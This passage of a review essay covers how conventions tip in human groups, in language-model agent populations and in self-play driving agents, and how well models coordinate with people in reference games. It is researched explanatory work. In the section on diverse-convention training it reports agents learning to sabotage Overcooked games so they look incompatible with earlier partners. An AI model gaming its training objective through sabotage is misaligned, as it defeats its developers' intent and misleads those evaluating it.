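Players get the same reward for matching on either name, so the tipping share is one half. Players know only what they have heard recently. If they knew exactly how common each name was, they would ignore any minority below that share.

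Suppose each player remembers the last 12 names that partners used, chooses the more common one, and tosses a coin if the two are tied. If a quarter of the group is committed to a new name, an uncommitted player will hear it from three of 12 partners on average. To switch, the player must hear it from at least seven, or hear it from six and win the coin toss. The chance of that is about 3.4%.

This share is small, but players who switch also use the new name with other people. The new name now comes up in 27.6% of meetings instead of 25%, and at that rate 5.4% of the uncommitted players will be using it. That raises the rate to 29%, which in turn raises their share to 6.8%. Growth is slow at first but never stops, and it eventually speeds up until everyone has switched.

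If only a fifth of the group is committed, the same process stalls. The share of converts rises only from 1.2% to about 1.6%. At that point, as many players drop the new name, because their memories have refilled with the old one, as pick it up.

In *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) simulated almost the same rule with 1,000 agents and found the border between the two outcomes at a committed group of about 24.2%. The border rises with the length of the agents' memory. Even agents who remember only four meetings need a committed group larger than 10% to move them, and agents who remember 100 need about 40%. As memory lengthens, the share of each name that agents remember gets closer to its true share, and the critical mass gets closer to one half.

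This changes the earlier result that people had no reason to adopt the convention of AI systems that made up 30% of the population and never switched. Those people knew the true share following each convention. If they went by their last dozen encounters instead, 30% would be enough to convert everyone.

The size of the minority needed also depends on payoffs. When Centola and colleagues made a match on the new name worth twice a match on the old one, a committed group of less than 10% could overturn the old name. When they made a match on the old name worth twice as much, a minority could still overturn it but had to be larger.

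The committed players also take the losses that come with moving first. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* points out that such losses can hold back a change that people have shared reasons to make. The other players avoid these losses because they switch only when their own recent meetings favour the new name.

### Ten groups and a photograph

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested the prediction on 194 people recruited online, in ten groups of 20 to 30. The players in each group saw the same picture of a person and had to give that person a name. They earned ten cents for a match and lost ten cents for a mismatch. Once all but at most two players were using the same name, the researchers' confederates all began entering a different one, such as "Mary". The other players could not tell who the confederates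 were or how many people were in the group.

In each of five trials, the researchers compared a group whose committed minority was below 25% with one where it was 25% or more. All five of the smaller minorities failed, including the largest, at 21%. By the last round, only 6% of the other players on average were using the new name. In all five groups with larger minorities, which ranged from 25% to 31%, most of the other players adopted the new name. In one trial, the group that switched had only one more confederate than the group that didn't.

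The researchers had used earlier games on the same website to estimate how far back players look, so they did not choose the memory length to fit these results. The 12-meeting rule also correctly predicted about 80% of individual choices, which is good evidence that the minority wins because players have short memories.

The 25% figure is less certain than the mechanism. It comes from ten groups that played for about 45 rounds each, and none had a committed minority between 21% and 25%. The players had invented the first name only minutes earlier and had no attachment to it. Centola and colleagues do not expect 25% to be universal. In a model where agents choose at random among the names they have heard, the critical mass is 10%, while observational studies of women in corporate leadership suggest 30% or 40%.

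It would be more useful to work out the threshold for a given population in advance. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) reports that Andreoni and colleagues showed in controlled experiments in 2021 that measurable features of a population predict its tipping point. In Centola and colleagues' model, memory length predicts the tipping point.

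The threshold also depends on how long one waits. Shymanski and colleagues simulated agents on grids and other networks who adopt whichever convention has been most common among their neighbours, while committed agents move around by swapping places with them. In many versions of the simulation, the committed agents always won eventually. How long they took depended on their number and, above all, on how much they moved. A minority that has not yet overturned the convention in such a population may therefore still do so.

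### Language models play the same game

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, replaced the people with copies of a language model. They tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama, all from 2023 or 2024. At each meeting, an agent received a prompt containing the rules, its last five meetings and its score, and picked a letter from a list of ten. It gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. The prompt described a two-player game and did not mention a wider group. Groups of 24 copies still settled on one letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models. Groups of 200 also settled on one letter.

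When the only choices were Q and M, a copy of Llama 3.1 with an empty memory picked each about half the time, but groups of copies settled on M more often than Q. The agents treated the two letters differently once they remembered earlier rounds. After an agent had failed to match its partner twice, playing one letter and then the other, it chose M next 85% of the time if its last partner had played M, but chose Q only 45% of the time if its last partner had played Q. Differences like this accumulate as agents meet, until the whole group favours one letter. Ashery and colleagues call the favoured letter the strong convention and the other the weak one.

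They then measured the critical mass in groups of 24 agents, or 48 for one model. They filled every agent's memory with successful meetings on one letter and added committed agents who always played the other. The critical mass ranged from 2% (one agent in 48) to 67%, which is a majority. Strong conventions generally took more committed agents to overturn than weak ones. Llama 3.1 groups that started on their weak letter abandoned it even without committed agents, so for those groups it hardly counts as an alternative convention.

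Bias has much the same effect here as unequal payoffs. The two letters earn the same points, but the agents behave as if one were worth more. Centola and colleagues' simulations show how far such a difference can move the threshold for overturning a convention.

### Larger groups and other models

Luck matters less as groups grow. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied large groups by first extracting the probability that each of four models would choose either of two words, given every possible memory. They then simulated agents that followed these probabilities, which takes much less computation than running the model at each meeting. The groups ranged from two agents to a million, according to Quadir's summary of the work for City St George's, University of London.

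In a small group, a few chance matches at the start can lead the agents to settle on either word. These chance effects average out as groups get larger, so the agents' shared bias determines the outcome. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size was two agents for one model and pair of words, and about 10,000 for another. The direction of the bias also depended on the model. When the choice was between "her" and "his", large groups based on Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while those based on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his", although single agents of all four models started with nearly the same preferences.

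The critical mass also depends on group size. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) found that it can rise or fall as a group grows, and that it levels off once the group is large enough. The paper also found that the critical mass depends on which convention is established and which one challenges it, so overturning the same convention may take a much larger minority for one rival than for another.

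All these studies come from overlapping teams, but Bin Tareaf (2026) ran the game independently in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, using 12 smaller models that anyone can download. Groups of 24 agents chose from ten names and remembered five meetings. Bin Tareaf then tested committed minorities of 10% to 40% on 11 of the models.

| Smallest tested minority that won in at least half of runs | Models |
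|---|---|
| 20% | Qwen3-32B, Qwen2.5-14B |
| 30% | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B |
| 40% | Qwen3-14B, Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-3-mini |
| None, up to 40% | Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B |
| No convention to overturn | Qwen1.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B |

None of the seven measured thresholds falls within the 21% to 25% range seen in people. They are all round numbers, so some of the true values could be a few points lower, but the thresholds vary too widely for rounding to explain the mismatch. They also don't consistently rise or fall with model size. Within the Qwen3 family, the model with 14 billion parameters needed a larger minority than either the smaller or the larger ones.

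Changes to the prompt that had nothing to do with the rules could matter as much as the choice of model. Phi-3 agents formed a convention in 90% of runs when their character description was written as a sentence, and in none when the same description was written as a table. Llama-3.1-8B, which never formed a convention in the standard version, always did so when the prompt described the agents as self-interested. A critical mass therefore depends on both the model and its instructions, so a developer who rewrites the instructions would have to measure it again.

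The outcome also depends on which agents can meet. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the probabilities extracted from the four models to simulate up to 100,000 agents on networks, where each could meet only certain others. Agents based on GPT-4o settled on "she" over "he" when everyone could meet everyone, but usually settled on "he" when each had four fixed partners. Agents based on Llama never agreed on "young" or "old" when everyone could meet everyone in a population of 1,000 or more, but always reached agreement when each had four fixed partners.

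In most of the settings, a smaller committed minority could overturn a convention on a network than in a fully mixed population, but overturning the strong conventions of Llama agents took a larger one. Nearly all experiments so far have used fully mixed groups, so their results could make a convention look more secure than it would be in use.

### Whether the models are repeating a known result

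The naming game is a well-known experiment, so language models' training data probably includes descriptions of it. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that Ashery and colleagues' agents may have recognised the game and reproduced published results. This problem, where a test covers material from the model's training data, is usually called data leakage.

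To check, Barrie and Törnberg showed 14 models the game's rules and asked each one ten times whether the rules resembled any theory in social science, what a player should do after a success, and how the game would end. Most recognised a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted that everyone would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also object that, after a success, the simulation's code limits an agent's options to the last name that matched, which would make agreement unsurprising.

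In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli answer that the rule about successful names is a standard part of the game and does not explain agreement across a group. Different pairs match on different names, so the group would stay divided if every player kept using its first successful name. Ashery and colleagues also asked the models whether they were facing one opponent or a whole population. The models always answered that they were facing one opponent, so they were not following a script about populations.

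Their better argument is that agents gave up established names when they met enough committed opponents, and some Llama 3.1 groups did so with no opponents at all. An agent following the textbook strategy would have kept using a name that had always worked. Recognising a coordination game also doesn't explain which letter should win, or why the answer should differ between models.

Bin Tareaf's benchmark tests this more directly and partly supports both sides. In the standard version, several models agreed on the first name in the list from the first meeting, which looks like a memorised answer or a shared habit rather than negotiation. But every agent had seen the names in the same order. When Bin Tareaf shuffled the list separately for each agent, the five models that had always agreed instantly needed 75 to 129 meetings to form a convention, instead of 50, the fewest the test could detect.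 They still settled on the same name as before. So the models adjusted to one another, but they also started with a shared preference for a particular name. Whether a model could identify an experiment when asked did not predict how it behaved in it.

The leakage objection therefore weakens the claim that language models developed the ability to form conventions from nothing. It casts less doubt on the measured thresholds, because Llama 2 would not have learned from any published experiment to keep its convention until two thirds of its group were committed to another. Whether agents learned to copy a partner from game theory papers or from ordinary conversation matters little to someone running a group of them, as long as they also do it outside the experiment.

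That last condition is the weak point. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) notes that the experimenters told the agents exactly how many points a match was worth. A purchasing agent told to "get a good deal" has no such score. It may try to match its partner's way of doing things, please the user, or do something else it picked up in training. The naming game shows what agents do when matching is the stated goal, but nobody has yet shown that they keep or abandon conventions in the same way when it isn't.

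### Why the thresholds cannot simply be averaged

Each of these groups contained either only people or only copies of one model. The 12-meeting rule shows why the critical mass in a mixed population need not fall between the values for those two kinds of group.

Suppose a fifth of the population are AI agents that copy whatever their last partner did, and everyone else is either committed or a person who remembers 12 meetings. The Llama 3.1 agents came close to copying this way in their second meeting, when they kept a successful name 99% of the time and dropped a failed one 97% of the time. The copying agents pass the new name on as often as they hear it, which makes it more common in people's memories. The critical mass then falls from 24.2% of the population to about 19.4%, so a committed fifth can overturn the convention, which it couldn't do among people alone.

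Suppose instead that the adaptable AI agents have a complete record of everyone's choices. They correctly ignore the new name until more than half of the population uses it, and every meeting with them reminds people of the old name. The critical mass rises to about 27%. The same number of AI agents can therefore make a human convention easier or harder to overturn, depending on what they remember. In the experiments with language models, the researchers chose how many meetings the agents remembered (five, or three in some runs), so we can't tell from those results which kind of agent a real product would be.

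Both calculations assume that people treat a meeting with a machine as evidence about the next person they will meet. The players in Centola and colleagues' experiment had to treat every meeting this way, because they could not tell the confederates from anyone else. People who know that a partner is a machine might disregard the encounter, so even a large committed minority of machines might not change the convention they follow.

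A real population would probably also include several different models. Qwen and GPT-4o drift towards opposite words when each interacts only with copies of itself, but these results don't predict what the two models would do together. Quadir reports that Flint and colleagues name mixed populations as a next step.

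## Why AI systems learn conventions that people do not share

The AI agents in the models so far started with a fixed convention. Real systems learn theirs in training, mostly in one of two ways. Some practise with copies of themselves and keep whatever works among the copies. Others learn from records of how people behave in one place and are then used somewhere else. Either way, an agent can do very well in training and still fail when it meets people who follow a different convention.

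### Practising with copies

Self-play, which trains an agent by having it play with copies of itself, has produced superhuman players of chess and Go without any records of human games. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2019) explains why this success doesn't carry over to coordination. Chess and Go are zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. If training reaches an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, no opponent can exploit the resulting strategy, and it doesn't matter which equilibrium the copies found.

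When an agent learns a coordination game by playing with copies of itself, the copies get the full payoff at every meeting whether they all keep left or all keep right. Training changes an agent's behaviour only when some other behaviour would earn more, and once the copies agree, nothing else does. An agent that learned to keep left has therefore not been trained to deal with a population that keeps right.

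Lerer and Peysakhovich demonstrated the problem in three simulated games. In the first, ten agents moved around a grid, each seeing only its immediate surroundings. An agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal, and lost 5 for hitting another agent and 0.1 for hitting a wall. The researchers ran the training 20 times. Some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right, and both kinds scored well. An agent scored worse when it was placed in a group that drove on the opposite side.

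In the second game, a speaker knew which of three coloured landmarks was the goal and could send one of 20 symbols to a listener, who had to go to that landmark. Any three different symbols can stand for the landmarks, so there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible languages. Speakers and listeners from separate training runs did badly together because they had learned different languages.

The third was a version of the stag hunt on an eight-by-eight grid. Stepping on a plant earned 1 point. Stepping on the stag earned both agents 5 points if they did it at the same moment, and nothing otherwise. Self-play failed to find the hunting convention in every run. Early in training, both agents hunt badly, so going after the stag rarely earns points, and they learn to gather plants instead. To get a group that hunted, the researchers had to train it with different payoffs, in which plants were worth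 nothing and reaching the stag alone earned a little. Self-play reliably reached the safer convention here, as in most of the long-run models, so the convention it reaches is not always a matter of luck.

### A few observations of the real group

Lerer and Peysakhovich's remedy was to show the agents a little of how the group they would join behaves. Let D be a set of observations, each recording a situation s and the action a that a member of the group took in it. During self-play, each agent i adjusts its policy π (its rule for choosing actions) to make this total as large as possible:

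R(π, partners) + λ Σ log π(s, a),

where the sum runs over the observations in D that concern agent i's role. R is the reward the agent can expect with its current training partners, which is all that ordinary self-play considers. The sum measures how well the agent's behaviour fits the observations. π(s, a) is the probability that the agent would do what the group member did. Its logarithm is zero if the agent would certainly do the same, about −0.7 if the chance is one half, and −4.6 if it is one in a hundred. The weight λ, which was 1 in the experiments, sets how much the fit counts against the reward.

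In the traffic game, 20 observations, two for each of the ten agents, were enough to get new agents onto the group's side of the road. Agents that only imitated those observations drove badly. The new agents could learn to drive from self-play, so they needed the observations only to indicate which of two conventions to learn.

In the language game, a speaker could learn the group's language by imitation alone, because it only had to match three goals with three symbols. A listener also had to navigate to the landmark. Imitation alone failed for the listener, but it did well when it combined self-play with a fairly small number of observations. In the stag hunt, agents that saw a moderate number of a hunter's actions often learned to hunt, and they outscored pairs that had trained together without observations.

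The method changes where learning starts. The observations move an agent's early behaviour towards the group's convention, past something like a tipping share, after which self-play leads the agent to adopt the convention fully. Lerer and Peysakhovich proved a version of this for a simple learning rule, in games where following a convention earns a higher reward the more closely an agent's partners follow it. In that setting, adding observations cannot prevent learning from reaching the group's convention if it would have done so anyway, and some observations let it reach the convention from starting points where it otherwise would not.

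The proof and the experiments assume that the group already has a stable convention and that the observations come from that group. In the experiments, the group consisted of other trained agents, so the results don't show that the method works with people.

### Self-play on real roads

Later researchers used recordings of human drivers. An early system, described in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024), trained on only 200 traffic scenes because its simulator was slow. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues used a much faster simulator, which let them give their simulated cars about 60 years of driving experience.

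Their cars earned a point for reaching a destination and lost one for colliding or leaving the road. That reward did not rule out driving in reverse or on the wrong side. So the researchers first fitted a rough imitation model to a sample of human driving, then penalised the cars during self-play whenever their choices differed from the model's. Lerer and Peysakhovich's method compares an agent with people only in the recorded situations, but this penalty applies in every situation the car encounters.

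To test the result, the researchers put one trained car among recordings of human traffic and counted the scenes in which it caused a collision.

| Training | Human driving data | Collisions the car caused |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% |
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 12.5% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% |
| Self-play with a penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% |

The cars trained by self-play alone also drove much faster and more aggressively, and 23% of the collisions they caused carried a substantial risk of serious injury, compared with 2% for cars trained with the penalty. The recorded drivers couldn't brake or swerve in response, so the absolute rates may be wrong for live traffic. In a set of 200 especially difficult scenes, the best cars' rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%.

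Developers can also put human conventions into the reward instead of using human recordings. GIGAFLOW, a large self-play driving system from 2025, learned to drive in a natural-looking way with this approach, but Cornelisse and colleagues point out that it took nine separately tuned reward terms. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes a system built on GIGAFLOW's ideas for the streets of Tartu, Estonia. Its cars got through intersections without colliding and nearly always turned from the correct lane, but they ignored stop signs and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. Self-play would encourage this reliance, because a car trains with copies of itself, which make room in exactly the way its driving depends on, and human drivers may not.

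### Carrying a local convention abroad

An agent that learns from human data doesn't invent its own convention, but it learns whichever one the data contains. If every car in the recordings keeps right, then "keep right" and "keep to the side this road is laid out for" fit the recordings equally well. Training on those recordings doesn't teach the agent which rule to follow, and the two rules lead to different behavior only when it drives in a country where cars keep left.

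Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, tested conflicting driving conventions with two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model. They fine-tuned each copy, which means they trained it further on a narrow set of examples. One copy learned US rules, under which drivers move right to let an emergency vehicle through, and the other learned Indian rules, under which they move left. In each simulated scene, an ambulance came up behind two cars on a two-lane road, each driven by one of the copies. A third model described the scene in words, and each copy chose an action such as changing lanes or holding its speed. A run counted as a failure if their choices conflicted and blocked the ambulance.

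The fine-tuned pair failed in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for a pair of ordinary GPT-3.5 models. Each fine-tuned driver was following a rule that would have cleared the road if the other driver had followed it too.

The gap is too large to be luck, but 40 runs of a single kind of scene aren't enough to estimate how often real vehicles would fail. Hammond and colleagues say the set-up may not reflect real driving, which involves complex sensors and continuous steering. The ordinary models' low failure rate also doesn't show that they had learned the right rule for any country, because two copies of one model may follow the same wrong rule. The most important limit for mixed populations is that both drivers were AI systems. A person who saw the next car pull left might wait or follow it, and the experiment didn't measure how often that would prevent the blockage.

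*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of failure in driving models trained on recordings from real cities. A model trained in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, reached its destination in 55% of test scenes there but only 37% in Boston, where traffic keeps right. In one Boston scene, a car drifted into the oncoming lane on its left, the side it had learned to keep to in Singapore, and hit another car head-on within four seconds.

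Most of the drop came from differences other than the side of the road, such as Singapore's narrower lanes. When Wang and colleagues flipped the Boston map so that traffic kept left, the Singapore model's success rate rose by only 1.5 percentage points. A Boston model's rate rose by 1.7 points on a flipped map of Singapore.

Self-play removed most of the failures. Wang and colleagues had copies of the Boston model practise on a map of Singapore, with a penalty for straying from its original driving style. Its success rate there rose from 42% to about 90%, without any recordings of Singapore drivers. *TerraZero* (2026) reports that a self-play model that had practised only on maps of US cities drove about as realistically in Singapore as one whose training included Singapore.

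These results don't necessarily contradict Lerer and Peysakhovich's, because their grid had no marked lanes, so left and right were equally good. A real road map shows each lane's direction, so an agent rewarded for following the lanes will end up on the local side. Self-play is therefore more likely to go wrong on conventions that no map records, such as who goes first when a road narrows. Wang and colleagues likewise warn that a map captures little of a place's driving culture.

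### What each remedy assumes

To train an agent by imitation, developers need plenty of recordings from the place where it will work. Adding self-play greatly reduces the amount they need, and a good map can replace some of the recordings. But someone still has to know in advance which population the agent will join.

Other methods try to prepare an agent for partners it knows nothing about. Coordinating with a partner one has never met or trained with is called zero-shot coordination. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a small game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to say which it is. Alice can turn a light on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Either player can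 also opt out for a reward of one point or less.

If both know that "on" means cat, they earn 10 by using the light. Two strangers have only an even chance of using the same code, so they average zero if Bob trusts the light. Removing the wall always earns them 10 − 5 = 5, so it is the best choice for strangers.

Other-play, a training method from 2020, leads agents to this choice. During training it randomly swaps labels that make no difference to the game, such as "on" and "off". Any code based on the light then fails half the time, so the agents learn to spend points on the wall instead. The designers have to identify the interchangeable labels beforehand, which is hard in a complicated environment. The method also needs a fallback like the wall. The simple driving game has none, and left and right are interchangeable, so other-play can't do better than chance. If people already share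 a code for the light, an agent that ignores it earns 5 points when it could have earned 10.

Another approach is to train one agent with partners who follow many different conventions. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) generate these partners one pair at a time in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*. Each new pair of agents must score well together but badly with earlier pairs, so that it can't repeat an old convention with small changes.

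This creates an incentive to cheat. In Overcooked, a video game in which players prepare meals together, an agent could put a plate in an odd place to see whether its partner recognised the signal, and sabotage the game if it didn't. The pair would look incompatible with the others even though they all cooked in much the same way. To prevent this, the researchers start some games with a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar partners, then switch to the familiar one without warning. An agent that has started sabotaging the game then loses points.

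In Overcooked, an agent trained on the finished collection did better with people than agents from ordinary self-play did, and better than people did with one another. The method assumes that the collection includes something close to what people do, and that the agent can identify its partner's convention in time. In the game, the agent can watch its partner for a few seconds first, but a car that knows both conventions for a two-lane road still has to identify which one applies before it meets oncoming traffic.

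An AI system can adapt to a partner during the encounter without anything being gathered or recorded in advance, but the encounter must last long enough and early mistakes must do little harm. Adaptation can also fail if both parties adapt at once, as when two people in a corridor keep stepping to the same side. Hayler and colleagues mention a 2024 video of two Waymo self-driving cars failing to coordinate with each other, which suggests that even cars from the same company can get stuck.

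### Whether language models can coordinate with strangers

Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, but they can still miss what people would find natural. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models in games where players do well by picking the option that stands out to everyone. The models often coordinated as well as people or better, but they consistently failed when what stands out depends on cultural nuance or a common-sense feel for numbers.

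Hayler and colleagues found worse results in tests of mostly late-2025 models. In the cat-and-dog game, pairs of different models generally scored well below the 5 points they could have guaranteed themselves. In one game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro recognised that neither code was better and used "on" for cat because it seemed the usual choice, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that the natural meaning of "on" was dog.

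The models weren't consistent in what they treated as natural. GPT-5.2 normally removed the wall about 75% of the time. When told that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall only 5% of the time and otherwise turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, which gave Bob no information. Models that wrote programs to play the game often relied on alphabetical order, matching "cat" with one signal and "dog" with the other. A German description of the same game could reverse the signals, since *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

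Hayler and colleagues helped the models with a short instruction to avoid any signal that an equivalent one could replace, and the models then consistently removed the wall. But the instruction also made them too cautious in games where they had time to work out a convention together.

In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) got much better results from models released later in 2026. They gave each model the rules of a game and up to two hours to write a program that would play well with programs the model had never seen. The model could test each draft only against copies of that draft. The researchers then paired programs from separate runs. The table shows average scores in one kitchen from a harder version of Overcooked, where partners have to establish a convention as they play.

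| How the player was made | Score with its own copy | Score with a stranger from the same method |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 194 | −30 |
| Other-play | 175 | −11 |
| Training with a varied population | 95 | 23 |
| Program by GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 214 | 177 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 231 | 218 |

The programs also worked well with programs from other companies' models. The models may have benefited from descriptions of the game in their training data, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because GPT-6 Astra beat all the older methods in the game's six standard kitchens even though it couldn't name any of them.

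When GPT-5.6 Sol played the cat-and-dog game directly, it removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2, so newer models are not always better at this. But its programs also beat the older methods in all six kitchens. Being able to test and revise a program seems to matter a great deal, and an agent that has to answer a stranger immediately can't do that.

AI systems can coordinate well with one another without following a human convention. Chirra and colleagues showed this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give one another limited hints. Many human players use a published system for interpreting hints, and a community-made bot follows it. The programs GPT-5.6 Sol wrote to play the game averaged 18.7 points with one another but 7.4 with the bot. When the researchers gave the model a written description of the system, its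 new programs scored 18.5 with the bot. With the same description, the scores of Claude Fable 5.1's programs with the bot rose from 14.9 to 20.3, close to the 21.1 that the bot scores with a copy of itself.

When an AI agent joins people who already share a convention, the easiest way to teach it the convention may be to describe it plainly. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026) applies this idea to driving, with a 20-section handbook for each country that covers traffic rules such as which side to drive on and whether drivers may turn on a red light. This works only for conventions that somebody has written down, and the agent still has to learn the rest from recordings or from the people it meets.

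## What happens when people and language models form conventions together

Many conventions are never written in a handbook because people make them up while talking. Colleagues settle on a nickname for a difficult client, or a family on a word for the junk drawer. An AI agent can't learn these names in training because people invent them only when they need them. It has to help make them, or at least pick them up during the conversation. Researchers have tested whether language models can do this with people, first in pairs and then in groups of 24.

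### How two people come to share a name

In the reference game, one player has to get another to pick out a figure that has no name. The figures are usually tangrams, arrangements of seven flat shapes that can look like a dancer, a rabbit or nothing in particular. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) seated pairs of students on either side of a screen and gave each student cards showing the same 12 tangrams. One student, the director, described the figures in order, and the other, the matcher, put their own cards in that order. They played six rounds, with the figures in a new order each time.

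One director began by describing a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". By the fourth round, the director had shortened this to "the ice skater". Across the eight pairs, the average description fell from 41 words per figure to 8, and the pairs misplaced only 2% of the figures.

The matcher plays a large part in shortening the descriptions. In the first round, matchers asked for more detail on about a third of the figures. Once a matcher has accepted a description, the director can rely on it next time and leave some of it out. *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games* (Hawkins, Frank and Goodman, 2019) confirmed this with 83 pairs who played online. Directors shortened a description more after the matcher had picked the right figure than after a mistake. They were most likely to keep the words they had used for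 only one of the 12 figures.

Different pairs ended up with different names for the same figure, and each pair kept using its own. Both are marks of a convention in Lewis's sense, in a population of two. Earlier experiments that Hawkins and colleagues cite found that such names don't carry over when a new matcher takes over.

### People with people, models with models

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) ran the game with students and GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. Each pair played 50 rounds with ten tangrams, in five blocks that each used every figure once. The partners swapped roles each round, and both found out immediately whether the matcher had chosen correctly. GPT-5 received the same instructions as the students, plus notes on formatting its answers. Nobody told the students whether they were playing with a person. The first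 experiment kept data from 109 students.

| Pair | Correct choices, first block | Correct choices, last block | Words per description, first block | Words per description, last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | about 99% | 58 | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | between 20 and 58 | about 30 |

The mixed pairs did better than guessing, which would be right one time in ten, so they were communicating, and they improved with practice. But after 50 rounds they still did worse than two people who had just met.

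The copies of GPT-5 began as badly as the mixed pairs and reached 86% by the second block, so being identical can't have been enough for them to understand each other from the start. They improved without shortening their descriptions. Their successive descriptions of a figure had about twice as much wording in common as those of human pairs. Jones and colleagues point out that a language model can look back at every earlier message word for word, and that writing a long message takes it no effort. Once both copies know which figure a 58-word description refers to, repeating the description works as well as using a name.

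A person can't easily use a 58-word description of triangles as a name. Analogies made up 68% of descriptions in human pairs but only 5% in pairs of GPT-5 copies. The copies otherwise listed geometric parts or combined them with an analogy. In mixed pairs, people often proposed short names that GPT-5 didn't adopt. Directors, the players giving the descriptions, normally stayed closer to their pair's earlier wording if it had worked, but GPT-5 showed no clear sign of doing this when describing figures to a person.

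### Why a human style was not enough

GPT-5's descriptions may have been too long and relied too much on geometry. Jones and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with 142 participants, who formed 32 human pairs and 78 mixed pairs. In half of the mixed pairs, the researchers prompted GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and make them shorter as the game went on.

The new prompt shortened messages to the length that human pairs used. Accuracy rose slightly, but both accuracy and overlap in wording stayed well below the levels of human pairs. With the new prompt, 59% of participants thought GPT-5 was a person, compared with 12% with the original prompt. An agent can therefore pass for a person and still be a poor partner for forming conventions.

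Two copies of GPT-5 with the same prompt became both brief and accurate, so the model could form short names. It had trouble only when the partner was human. Jones and colleagues conclude that forming conventions depends on the pair, not on either member alone. Partners need to interpret figures in similar ways before they can build on each other's descriptions. Two people who hear "leaping dancer" probably look for the same raised arm, but a person and a model might agree on the phrase and apply it to different figures.

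This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure how either partner saw the figures. It ruled out message length as the cause and made style less likely, which leaves differences in interpretation as the best candidate.

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, also found that mixed pairs do badly. They used photographs of baskets and a later model, GPT-5.2, and each of their 89 pairs kept the same roles for four rounds. Human pairs' accuracy rose from 80% to over 90%. When GPT-5.2 described baskets to a person, accuracy began at 85% and then dropped by about 15 percentage points a round. Some of these people asked GPT-5.2 questions at first, then appeared to give up. When a person described baskets to GPT-5.2, accuracy began lower than in any other kind of pair and didn't improve.

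The two experiments got different results when models played with their own copies. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, pairs of GPT-5.2 got worse, from 92% to 77%, partly because the director sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order in later rounds. Zeng and colleagues had switched off the model's reasoning so that it would answer quickly, whereas Jones and colleagues had left theirs on a low setting. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 pairs showed no steady decline, though Zeng and colleagues ran only one or two pairs at each setting. Zhao and Conwell (2025), cited in *TRACE* (2026), tested five earlier models on tangrams and found that the model pairs did not form conventions as human pairs did. Whether models can form conventions with one another therefore seems to depend on the model and the set-up, but pairs of a person and a model lagged behind human pairs in both of the experiments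 that included them.

If the problem comes from differences between partners, two different models should have it too. In a few extra games, Zeng and colleagues paired GPT-5.2 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and the pair had fallen to 50% by the last round whichever model was directing. Pairs of GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 began at 33% or less. With only one or two games per combination, these results are only suggestive.

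Training may help where prompting doesn't. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025), Vaduguru and colleagues trained models to be understood and to keep their messages short. According to Jones and colleagues, these models developed conventions with human listeners. But the model always spoke and the person always listened, so the model never had to adopt a name that a person had invented.

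### From pairs to groups

A person in a pair can adjust to one odd partner. In a group, each player has to find wording that will also work with the next partner, and the one after that. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, studied this with groups of 24 in which 0, 12.5, 33.3, 50 or 75% of the players were AI agents. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an Alibaba model that can interpret images. Each of the 40 rounds went like this:

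1. Chance paired the players, with new partners every round.
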